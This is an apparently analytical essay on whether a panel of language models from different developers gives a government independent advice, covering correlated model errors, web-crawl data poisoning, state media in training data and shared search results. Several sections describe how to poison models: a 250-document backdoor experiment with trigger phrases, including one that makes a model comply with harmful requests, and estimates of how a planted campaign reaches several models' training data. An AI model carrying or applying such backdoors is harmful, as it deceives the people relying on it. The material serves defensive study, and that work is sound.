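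To escape detection, the attacker must also have subverted the second compiler in a way that affects this check. Wheeler, in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, points out that the defender can choose the second compiler after the attack has taken place, or even write one. In the minister's case, the defender chooses first, so an adversary who knows which three models she uses can test material on all of them before publishing anything.

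The second method is to build the variants so that one input cannot compromise all of them, as *N-Variant Systems* (Cox et al., 2006) describes. Many attacks on software work only if the malicious input contains the exact address of something in the computer's memory. The defender therefore runs two variants of one program, with every address in the first beginning with a 0 and every address in the second with a 1. Both variants receive the same input and behave identically as long as it is harmless. An address that works in one variant is invalid in the other, so the attack crashes that other variant and a monitor stops the system. This defense works even if the attacker knows how it is built, but it doesn't stop attacks that need no such address.

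Language models offer no comparable guarantee, since a well-made false page may mislead all of them. The ministry can control which pages each model receives, but it cannot ensure that a page that misleads one model won't mislead the next.

### Outputs that should be identical

These methods also require knowing when results agree. Correct versions of the anti-missile program should give the same 241 results, and an untampered compiler's executable should match the recompiled one bit for bit. Even in software, this takes care. In an earlier experiment with the same problem, correct programs appeared to disagree because they did their calculations in different orders, so Knight and Leveson gave every student the same function for comparing numbers. A ministry can similarly run programs from several language models on the same inputs and compare the results, which may reveal tampering as well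 as accidental errors.

Advice is harder to compare because two honest advisors may differ. After reading the same reports, one model may say that the village has probably fallen and another that it is still contested, even if neither is corrupted or careless. If the minister's staff treat every such difference as an alarm, they will spend their days investigating false alarms. If they ignore small differences, an adversary can aim to cause only a small difference, and "probably fallen" may be enough to get the withdrawal order signed. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it is for compilers, because two models answering yes or no at random would agree half the time, while two long executables will hardly ever match by chance.

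## How often models from different developers make the same mistake

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so their agreement does not show whether one would catch the other's mistakes. Researchers therefore look at the questions that language models get wrong and subtract the overlap expected by chance.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Suppose the ministry tests two models on 1,000 four-option questions, and each model gets 200 wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 40 questions. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 110, and that they choose the same wrong answer on 55 of those.

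*Agreement when both err* is 50%, because the models chose the same wrong option on 55 of the 110 questions they both got wrong. Each question has three wrong options, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. With ten answer options, they would agree one time in nine, so the figure means little without the chance level. It also doesn't reflect how often both models fail. Two models that both failed on only four questions and chose the same wrong option on two of them would also score 50%.

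The *phi coefficient* is the error correlation *r* from the formula for effective votes. For models that are wrong with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂,

φ = [P(both wrong) − *p*₁*p*₂] / √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

In the example, phi is (0.11 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.44. It does not measure whether the models gave the same wrong answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine the two ideas in a chance-adjusted similarity that they call CAPA:

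κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is the share of questions on which the models give the same answer, right or wrong. The two models are both right on 710 questions and share a wrong answer on 55, so *c*_obs is 0.765. *c*_exp is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies that spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options, which is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.653. The similarity is therefore 0.32, where zero means no more agreement than chance would produce. On the questions both models get wrong, if they never chose the same wrong answer, the similarity would be 0.16, and if they always did, it would be 0.48.

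When a model gives a probability for every option, Goel and colleagues use those probabilities instead of the model's top answer. Two models that narrowly prefer different options therefore count as more alike than two models that are each certain of a different option.

### Different developers, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, and it uses existing answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, run by Stanford, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. Pairs there agreed 42% of the time on average when both were wrong, compared with 13% expected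 by chance, and every pair exceeded the chance level.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others fixed. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 2.2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy had a much larger effect. They estimated that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree 13.5 points more often than two average ones. On the Hugging Face data, the effects were closer in size, at 6.6 points for a shared company, 7.6 for a shared base architecture (the underlying design of the network) and 5.0 for accuracy. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two.

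Goel and colleagues studied 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard and also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted the models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its band from other developers.

More recent models also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. When the researchers added three Gemini models, the average error correlation was 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 between Gemini models. A ministry would have gained almost no independence on this task by buying its second model from a different developer instead of the same one.

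Pairing a leading model with a small open one brought the correlation (phi) down to 0.07. Some of that drop comes from the difference in error rates. On average, the leading models were wrong 11% of the time and the small open ones 34%. At those rates, phi cannot exceed 0.49 even when the weaker model repeats every mistake of the stronger one. But 0.07 is far below that limit, so the two groups did tend to fail on different questions.

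The correlation between two models can change greatly with the task. Kohli found that Claude and Gemini had the most similar errors of all 36 pairs in a nine-model panel, with a phi of 0.60. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compares forecasts on 568 questions, reports a correlation of 0.74 between the two. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports only 0.12 across 62 tasks, on which eight other models correlated with one another at 0.90 on average. The versions of Claude and Gemini may also have differed between studies. The minister can therefore infer little from a low correlation in someone else's test about how two models will behave on questions about the war.

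### What shared mistakes do to a panel

Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent models of the same accuracy would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

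Kohli estimates that human panels would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on three tasks of this kind, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The comparison favours the people for two reasons. First, the human panels are simulated by drawing ten labels for each item from the hundred that annotators had given it, as if each item had a new panel of strangers. A ministry's analysts, who share an office and a training course, may be more alike. Second, the correct answer was defined as whatever most annotators had chosen, so a misconception common to most people would count as the truth, and a model that avoided it would be marked wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* scores forecasts against actual events, so it does not have this second problem. The errors of its three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, though the human range comes from earlier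 research on different questions.

Shared errors also limited a larger panel of models tested on law, a field closer to government work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This may not mean more agreement than Kim's 60%, because the paper gives no chance level and does not explain how it counts questions that only one model failed. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model failed would score 100%, and questions that two models failed would average 67% even if both chose at random among the wrong options.

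A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, so the majority often outvoted a correct answer. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. That conclusion is too strong for a buyer who doesn't know in advance which model is best in a given field, because the vote beat eleven of the 15 models, and their average accuracy was 74.6%.

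Averaging numerical answers from different models may not cancel their errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi problems. These problems ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. The researchers measured each error in powers of ten and found that all 15 models tended to guess too high for small quantities and too low for large ones, with answers drifting towards about a million.

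The average errors of two different models on the same problem correlated at 0.83. A few problems with enormous answers inflated that figure, and measures less sensitive to them gave 0.60 to 0.69, even after removing the drift towards a million. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures that Fortuna and Bertalanič tried did significantly better than a team made up only of the most accurate model.

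Estimates based on correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail on the same problem. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The observed rate is based on only 17 problems, and Chen's margin of error runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

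### Could the tests exaggerate the overlap?

When an answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly are all marked wrong together, which makes their errors look correlated. The effect on average correlations seems small. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the correct answers in one dataset, the average correlation among ten small judges rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the answers in their answer key as possibly wrong, and removing those problems changed the models' shared error by about 5%.

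Counts of questions that every model failed are less reliable. The Colombian test had only five such questions. One required a document the models had not received, Manrique and colleagues classed another as ambiguous, and a third depended on a disputed legal doctrine.

Some questions are harder than others, and Eckhardt and Lee showed that this alone is enough to make separately built programs fail together. Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and found that it explained 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent models, or 14% with a finer scale. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the failures of small models. Adjusting for it left the correlation among leading models unchanged on one dataset and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Neither adjustment can remove the full effect of difficulty, because a question that people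 or small models find easy may still be hard for all the leading models.

Two models may also give the same wrong answer because it is unusually plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by estimating, from the other models in the test, how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide. Only agreement beyond that level counts as similarity between the pair. This correction helps explain why two models are alike, but a ministry that wants to know how often its panel of models will fail should leave it out. Shared errors mislead the minister whether they come from a plausible wrong answer or from the models' common ancestry.

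The Fermi study's results may not carry over to the commercial models a ministry would buy. Eleven of its 15 models had fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training), and none could use extended reasoning. However, a study of small models is more likely to understate than overstate how often models from different developers make the same mistakes, because Kim, Goel and Hossain and their colleagues all found more similar errors among more capable models.

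Multiple-choice questions are the most serious difficulty, since a minister rarely gives her advisors a fixed list of answers. Models agree on a wrong answer more easily when there are only a few to choose from, but they can also guess the right one. When Chen gave models graduate-level science questions without the options, no model answered correctly on 12.7% of them, a higher rate than with the options. A panel of language models graded those answers, so shared grading mistakes may have affected the figure. Without fixed options, models that are all wrong can also give different answers, and that disagreement would at least alert the minister's staff. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often all models are wrong and overstate how often they give the same wrong answer.

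### Accidental mistakes and planted falsehoods

All these studies used questions that nobody had tampered with, so they measure correlated error, the tendency of models to make accidental mistakes on the same questions. A ministry that fears disinformation also needs to know about correlated susceptibility, the tendency of models to accept the same planted falsehoods. One does not determine the other. Two models that share no accidental mistakes might still both accept the claims on whatever page a search returns first, while two that make the same mistake about Colombian procedure might differ in whether they accept claims from a newly created news site.

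Models from different developers may share a susceptibility to manipulation more than they share accidental mistakes. A planted page presents the same wrong answer to every model that reads it, and the adversary can choose the question and test the attack beforehand. Better models may also be better at finding and following the relevant passage in a document, which prevents accidental mistakes when the document is true but could spread the same error when it is false.

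Deliberate manipulation could also produce less overlap than accidental errors do. A common misconception may have been on thousands of web pages for years and reached every developer's models, but a new falsehood has to get into each model's search results or training data, and may get into only one. If the subject is well documented, the models may also all have learned enough accurate information to reject it. And some of the measured overlap in accidental errors comes from bad answer keys and ambiguous questions, which have nothing to do with deception. The figure of 0.56 for three leading models is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how strongly their susceptibility to manipulation is correlated.

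One fact-checking study is closer to the minister's problem because all its models judged claims against the same fixed evidence, although nobody had planted that evidence to deceive them. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model from Google and a large Qwen model from Alibaba made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The models' caution mattered more than their developer, and the most useful second opinions came from pairing a cautious model with a decisive one.

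In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) deliberately tried to deceive models. They took 1,090 rumours from six news events and used one small OpenAI model to arrange true fragments into social media posts that suggested each rumour without stating it. For example, posts about the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* first mentioned that a police officer was at the scene, and later that he had died. Models concluded that he was the first victim, which the posts did not establish.

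Hu and colleagues showed the posts to 14 models from four families. Twelve accepted more than 65% of the rumours, and the average for the commercial models was 74.4%. One attacker with one cheap model could thus mislead models from several developers without tailoring the posts to each. However, on the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, the full method succeeded 77% of the time, while posts written from a single prompt succeeded only 27% of the time. A ministry that tested its panel with crude forgeries could therefore greatly underestimate how often the models would be fooled.

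These rates still don't give the joint fooling rate for models from different developers, because Hu and colleagues took majority votes among five runs of one model. If three models each accept 74.4% of the rumours, the share that all three accept could be anywhere from 23% to 74%. It would be 41% if the models' errors were independent. To find the actual share for a real panel, researchers would have to record which models accepted each rumour.

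Falsehoods planted in training data are harder to test for, because a model can answer factual questions correctly and still be influenced by the falsehoods. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false documents and then compared their answers to direct questions with their choices in a game that depended on the same facts. Even when a model answered the direct question correctly, the false documents shifted its choices towards the planted answer. In a second experiment, on misleading Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, models that no longer repeated an inflated number of arrests still repeated the claim that people had been arrested for arson. Three models could likewise all answer factual questions about the front line correctly and still all lean towards advising a withdrawal, so a test of shared susceptibility has to cover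 the models' advice as well as their factual answers.

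## Shared web data in pretraining

One web page can enter the training data of several models because developers collect text from some of the same places. At this stage, the danger for the minister is a lasting falsehood rather than a false story in last night's news. Suppose an adversary sets up a fake institute whose website falsely claims that the region around the village voted in 1991 to join the neighbouring country. If all three of her models learned the claim from that website, they may go on agreeing about it until their developers replace them.

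### The route from one page to three models

Common Crawl is a small Californian nonprofit that has copied billions of web pages since 2008, and many open training collections draw on its free archive. For *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, Baack (2024) interviewed its director and its main engineer. The crawler runs almost automatically and gives priority to domains that many other sites link to, so it may miss a new institute's website. It is more likely to copy a comment on a popular site, or a page on a lapsed domain that still has plenty of incoming links. It also doesn't copy websites in full, so it may collect some of the institute's pages and miss others.

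The raw archive contains too much pornography, hate speech and repeated menu text to train a model on directly, so developers use filtered versions. Baack found that most use a version made by someone else, such as C4, from Google's parent company Alphabet, or Pile-CC, from the research group EleutherAI. The filters behind the popular versions are simple and often screen only for pornography and boilerplate, so a calm, grammatical page about a vote in 1991 would probably pass.

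Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, is a bigger obstacle to a campaign than to a single page. If an adversary posts the same article on five hundred sites, deduplication may leave only one copy. The adversary can avoid this by having a language model write five hundred different articles, though software that detects near-matches may still remove some of them.

The chance that a page reaches all three models depends on how much of the crawling and filtering their developers share. Suppose a crawler captures the page half the time, and each set of filters keeps a captured page 60% of the time. Any one model then has a 30% chance of learning from the page, but the chance that all three do varies widely.

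| What the three developers share | Page reaches a given model | Page reaches all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 2.7% |
| The crawl, but not the filters | 30% | 10.8% |
| One filtered version of the crawl | 30% | 30% |

The figures are invented and based on the assumption that separate crawls and filters are independent. Real filters tend to reject the same kinds of page, so the first two rows probably understate the risk.

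### What is known about the overlap

Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used a filtered version of Common Crawl. The count may be higher, because some developers, including OpenAI for GPT-4 and Meta for Llama 2, published nothing about their data. Filtered Common Crawl data made up more than 80% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the data for OpenAI's GPT-3. These models are from an earlier generation, so the figures don't measure how much the minister's current models have in common.

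Developers also add smaller collections they consider high quality, such as snapshots of Wikipedia. A snapshot preserves each article as it stood when it was copied, so a false sentence may remain in it even if volunteers delete it from the site an hour later. Public code repositories such as GitHub are another common source, and they too accept uploads from almost anyone. They hold documentation as well as code, though a planted file there seems more likely to affect advice about software than answers about a referendum.

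Researchers can compare open collections directly. Hagar and Bandy (2025), in *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl*, released records of the web addresses in three of them, showing which sites each set of filters kept. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for most commercial models, so a ministry that wants to know how much its three models' data overlap has to ask the developers or infer it from the models' behaviour.

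### Where the pipelines differ

Some developers have sources that others lack. Google crawls the web for its own search engine, and Common Crawl's founder wanted to give smaller organisations comparable data. Facebook and the *New York Times* now block Common Crawl from most or all of their pages, and more and more sites want to charge for their text. A developer that pays for a newspaper's archive therefore has accurate reporting on the region it covers, which a competitor may lack.

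A licensed archive only adds other sources to counter the fake institute's page, which stays in the training data. Restrictions on crawling may even help the adversary, who has good reason to allow it. As newspapers withdraw from the free archive, planted pages would compete with fewer accurate ones.

Different filters can remove the page altogether, but a buyer can rarely find out what a commercial developer's filters look for. The date when a developer stopped collecting text is a more reliable difference, because a model whose data is older than the institute's website can't have learned from it. Keeping one older model on the panel would therefore give some protection against a recent campaign, but that model would need to look up recent events, and reading pages at question time has its own risks. Another option is a model trained on a national corpus built without a web crawl.

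### The 250-document experiment

Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a model's training data to poison it. This would make large models hard to poison, since they train on far more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

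The researchers planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appears. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data. After training, they added the trigger to 300 prompts and measured the increase in perplexity, which is how unpredictable the models' text is. They counted an increase of 50 as a successful attack.

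The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, with the increase exceeding 200 by the end of training. The largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another backdoor, which made a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. They also found it in fine-tuning, a form of post-training on examples of good answers. The backdoor in that case made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Further pretraining on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor, but slowly and unevenly. Two developers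 who collected the same poisoned pages might therefore end up with backdoors of different strength if one trained on them early and the other late.

The experiment leaves out several things that matter to the minister. The researchers put the documents directly into the training data, so the documents did not have to be found by a crawler or pass a filter. A quality filter might well have removed pages full of random tokens. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoors from pretraining would survive realistic post-training, and their largest model was small by commercial standards.

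Most importantly, the experiments tested backdoors rather than false beliefs. Ordinary text hardly ever contains a backdoor's trigger phrase, so it doesn't contradict the backdoor. A page about an invented referendum, for example, competes with every accurate history of the region. The number of pages needed to change a model's belief may therefore grow with the number of accurate ones, and 250 pages might be enough only for a subject that few people have written about.

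### What a near-constant number would mean for a shared crawl

Souly and colleagues did not test whether one set of web pages could poison several developers' models, so the consequences for a panel must be inferred. There are three if their result holds for commercial models and for the kind of poisoning a ministry fears.

Choosing models of different sizes would not help if 250 documents are enough at any size, because one campaign could work against all of them. Size would matter if an attacker needed a fixed share of the training data. At 0.1%, the share one earlier experiment assumed, the attacker would need about 7,000 documents of this length for the smallest model and 155,000 for the largest, so a campaign big enough for one model on the panel might be far too small for another.

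Mixing the shared crawl with other text would not help much either. A developer that takes only a tenth of its data from Common Crawl may still collect the same 250 pages as one that takes nine tenths. Two collections could share only 1% of their text and still both contain the pages that matter, so the percentage of overlap, even if developers published it, would be a poor measure of how exposed a panel is to one campaign.

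Publishing in bulk would also remove most of the benefit that separate crawls seemed to offer in the table. Suppose the adversary publishes 1,000 differently worded pages, each with a 30% chance of reaching any given model. Each developer would collect about 300 pages, and more than 99.9% of the time all three would collect at least 250, whether or not they used the same crawl. This assumes that each page is included or excluded independently, but pages on one website tend to be included or excluded together. Protection then comes from a crawler or filter that excludes the entire campaign, for example because every page cites the same unknown institute. Developers who share a crawl lose the chance that one of their separate crawlers would have missed the campaign.

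Placing this much text may not be hard. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Those tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training dataset. That is more than a thousand times the share that 250 documents made up of the largest model's training data.

### State media in the training data

Some governments already put large amounts of one-sided text on the web, so researchers can study how it affects models from several developers. Waight, Yang and colleagues did this in six linked studies, published in *Nature* in May 2026 as *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. They were not looking for poisoning, and they say they have no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence language models.

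First they searched CulturaX, an open multilingual collection derived from Common Crawl, for text from Chinese state media. They compared its 189.5 million Chinese documents with two sets of articles: news that the state had scripted for newspapers, and articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's website, explains that the researchers broke each text into five-word sequences and counted a match when the sequences overlapped enough. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, which is 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned plenums of the party's Central Committee, 24% matched.

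A matching page may only quote a state article at length, so a match doesn't prove that the whole page is propaganda. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* reports that only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains, so a developer who excluded all those domains would still have collected some 2.7 million of the documents. Lantern's summary of *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that Common Crawl's raw archive also held content from 325 of the 326 Chinese government and state media domains that researchers looked for.

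Developers of commercial models do not disclose their training text, so the second study tested whether the models had learned from similar text. Waight and colleagues gave the models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media, and the models completed 3–10% of them almost exactly. The models completed phrases from the general Chinese web no more often. This suggests that the developers had collected state media text, but not that they had all collected it from the same place.

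In the third study, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on Chinese documents. After 6,400 documents of scripted news, its Chinese answers about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. The original model answered yes when asked whether China was an autocracy, while a version with the added training called China a democracy. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that other state media had a smaller effect, and that ordinary Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

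This experiment is closer to the minister's problem than the backdoor experiment, because it changed how a model answers ordinary questions. It does not give a threshold comparable to the 250 documents. The researchers added all the text at the end of training, and Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* cautions that recently added documents tend to influence a model more. The same articles scattered through a full training run might have had less effect.

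The fourth and fifth studies compared commercial models' answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English. In one test, nine people judged pairs of answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. Answers to questions unrelated to China did not differ meaningfully between the two languages, which makes it unlikely that the models are simply more polite in Chinese. The difference also appeared with questions from real users and questions about Russia and North Korea.

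The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. It compared models' answers to questions about each country's leaders and institutions, asked in English and in that language. In countries with little press freedom, the answers in the local language were more favourable to those in power than the English ones, but there was little difference in countries with a free press. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, but we would expect it if the Chinese results reflect a general mechanism.

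### The same tests on current models

By the time the paper had spent almost a year and a half in review, the companies had largely retired the models in it, so the researchers repeated their analyses on newer ones. *Cross-National Audit* covers GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and four other models from the same five companies. Using about 135 questions per country, the researchers again found that the less free a country's press, the more favourable the answers in the local language. The original audit had covered only models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the new one is better evidence that changing developers does not remove the effect.

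Two features of the method are reasons for some caution. Language models judged which answer was more favourable, as they had in the original audit, and four of the six new judges were also among the models being tested. The researchers also excluded questions that a model refused to answer, which they had not done before. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so the two models' results are based on different sets of questions.

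According to *Memorization Evidence*, the newer models also completed more of the state media phrases from memory than the older models did. Part of the increase may come from changes in the test. The researchers told the newer models to continue the text without comment, allowed them longer answers, and accepted a match anywhere in the answer. The older models had received a simpler instruction and had much less room to produce a match. The comparison between state media and ordinary web text is more reliable, because each model was tested the same way on both. The newer models still completed state media phrases more often than phrases from ordinary web text.

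### Comparing languages instead of developers

A vote among the minister's models cannot correct a slant that they all share. Let *s*(*m*, *ℓ*) be how favourable model *m*'s answer is to a government when someone asks in language *ℓ*. A simple way to break this down is

*s*(*m*, *ℓ*) = *t* + *a*_*m* + *b*_*ℓ*

where *t* is what a fair reading of the evidence would give, *a*_*m* is the model's own slant, perhaps from its post-training, and *b*_*ℓ* is the slant that every model picks up from text in that language. Averaging several models in one language gives *t* + (average of *a*) + *b*_*ℓ*. More models may bring the average of *a* closer to zero if their own slants point in different directions, but they leave *b*_*ℓ* unchanged.

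Comparing the models with each other does not reveal the slant either, because *b*_*ℓ* cancels out when two models are compared in the same language, leaving *a*₁ − *a*₂. If the staff instead ask one model in two languages, the model's own slant cancels out, leaving the difference between the languages, *b*₁ − *b*₂.

Suppose the adversary's government controls the press in its own language, so that *b* is 0.3 in that language and zero in English. Suppose also that *t* is zero and the three models' own slants are 0.1, 0 and −0.1. In the adversary's language, their answers score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. All three lean the same way, and a reader would see reasonable agreement among three companies. In English, they score 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Changing the language shifts each model's score by 0.3, which is more than the largest difference between any two developers' models in the same language, 0.2.

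The minister's staff could therefore ask each model about the disputed region in their own language, in the adversary's and in English. If the answers vary much more by language than by developer, the likely cause is the models' training text. This comparison is useful because the answers themselves don't indicate where a claim came from. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that the researchers fear models can pass on a state's message as apparently objective information.

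A difference between languages does not show which version is right, since English-language coverage of a war can also be one-sided. The comparison also works poorly for languages such as Spanish or Arabic, in which no single government controls most of what people write. The slant can spread from one language to another, too. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on Chinese state media, its answers in other languages also became more favourable to China, most of all in languages with similar writing, such as Japanese. This spread makes the gap between languages smaller than the slant itself. A deliberate campaign could nearly close the gap by translating the fake institute's pages into every language the ministry is likely to use.

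## Shared search results and thinly covered topics

Even if the minister's three models were trained on entirely different text, they could all have retrieved the same false report about the village this morning. Whether that happens depends on how each assistant searches the web and how much accurate reporting is available.

### From question to answer

When an aide asks whether the village has fallen, an assistant with web access goes through five steps:

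1. *Query.* The model turns the question into search terms, such as the village's name and "captured".
2. *Index.* A search engine looks up the terms in its index, a catalogue of pages that its crawler has already collected.
3. *Ranking.* The engine sorts the matching pages, for instance by how closely they fit the terms, how recent they are and how many other sites link to them.
4. *Reading.* The assistant passes text from the first few pages to the model.
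5. *Answer.* The model writes a reply based on that text. It may name the source, express doubt or state the claim as fact.

A model's training affects the search terms it chooses and how it treats what it reads, but not which pages are in the index or how they rank. The search terms also favour the adversary, because they match pages that report the village's capture, and journalists seldom report that a village has not been captured.

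Separate search engines help much less in a data void, where few pages compete with a planted one. Suppose each of three models has a 50% chance of accepting a planted page's false claim when it reads the page, independently of the others. On a well-covered topic, the page might have a 20% chance of ranking among the first few results. All three models then accept the claim 2.5% of the time if they share a search engine (0.2 × 0.5³), but only 0.1% of the time if they use three engines that rank pages independently ((0.2 × 0.5)³). In a data void, the page might have a 95% chance of ranking that high on each engine, so using three engines only lowers the rate from 11.9% to 10.7%.

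### Which assistants share a search engine

Microsoft's Copilot uses the company's own search engine, Bing, and Google's Gemini uses Google Search. Developers without a search engine have to license results, run their own crawler or do both, and they can change suppliers without telling their customers. xAI's Grok also draws on posts from the social network X. In *Talking points*, an analysis for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) found that Grok cited individual posts, unlike the three other chatbots tested.

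Audits of chatbots usually record which pages the chatbots cite, but not which search index the pages came from. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) chose four chatbots partly because they use major search engines, but did not identify the engines. On one day in April 2025, they asked each chatbot 13 yes-or-no questions based on Kremlin-linked claims, repeating each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. They then counted links to the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material.

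Copilot linked to the network in 28 of its 104 answers and ChatGPT in none, although Microsoft had adopted the same OpenAI model, GPT-4o, for Copilot the year before. The two assistants must have differed in how they searched, filtered or cited pages. A ministry could therefore get more varied evidence from two assistants that share a model than from two that use different models but the same search supplier.

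However, links are an incomplete guide to what a model has picked up. Gemini never linked to a Pravda site, but it gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude had two ways of searching the web and that only one produced citations. The ministry would have to ask the suppliers whether its models share an index, because comparing cited links might miss the overlap.

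### Two models and the village of Volnoye

The Index's test, published in October 2026, compared Claude Sonnet 5, from the American company Anthropic, with Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. The researchers wrote questions about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. The two models repeated the claims almost equally often but differed in what they added.

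| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that repeated the claim | 70% | 71% |
| Of these, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |
| Of these, presented it as true | 28% | 48% |
| Of these, did neither | 12% | 32% |

Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all 128 answers, and Mistral in about 34%. If both models answered the same questions, they could both have presented it as true on anywhere from zero to 20% of them, or about 7% if their errors were independent. In that case, both must have repeated the claim, with or without a caveat, on at least 41% of the questions. A ministry that uses a program to extract the claims from each answer and discard the caveats would therefore see the models agree on many falsehoods that one of them had repeated with a caveat.

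When asked about Volnoye, the Ukrainian village that Russia's defence ministry claimed to have taken, Claude attributed the claim to the ministry. It added that every report it had found came from the state outlets Sputnik and TASS, and that it could find no confirmation from Ukrainian officials or independent monitors. One of Mistral's answers was a plain yes, with the ministry named as the source. Claude's caveat would give staff who read both answers a reason to check the claim, but if they compared only the claim and its named source, the two models would appear to agree.

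The comparison also depends on chance. The researchers asked Mistral the question eight times, and its answers fell into four categories:

- It found no evidence that Russia had taken Volnoye.
- It reported the claim, with a warning that Russia sometimes exaggerates its gains.
- It attributed the claim to the ministry without comment.
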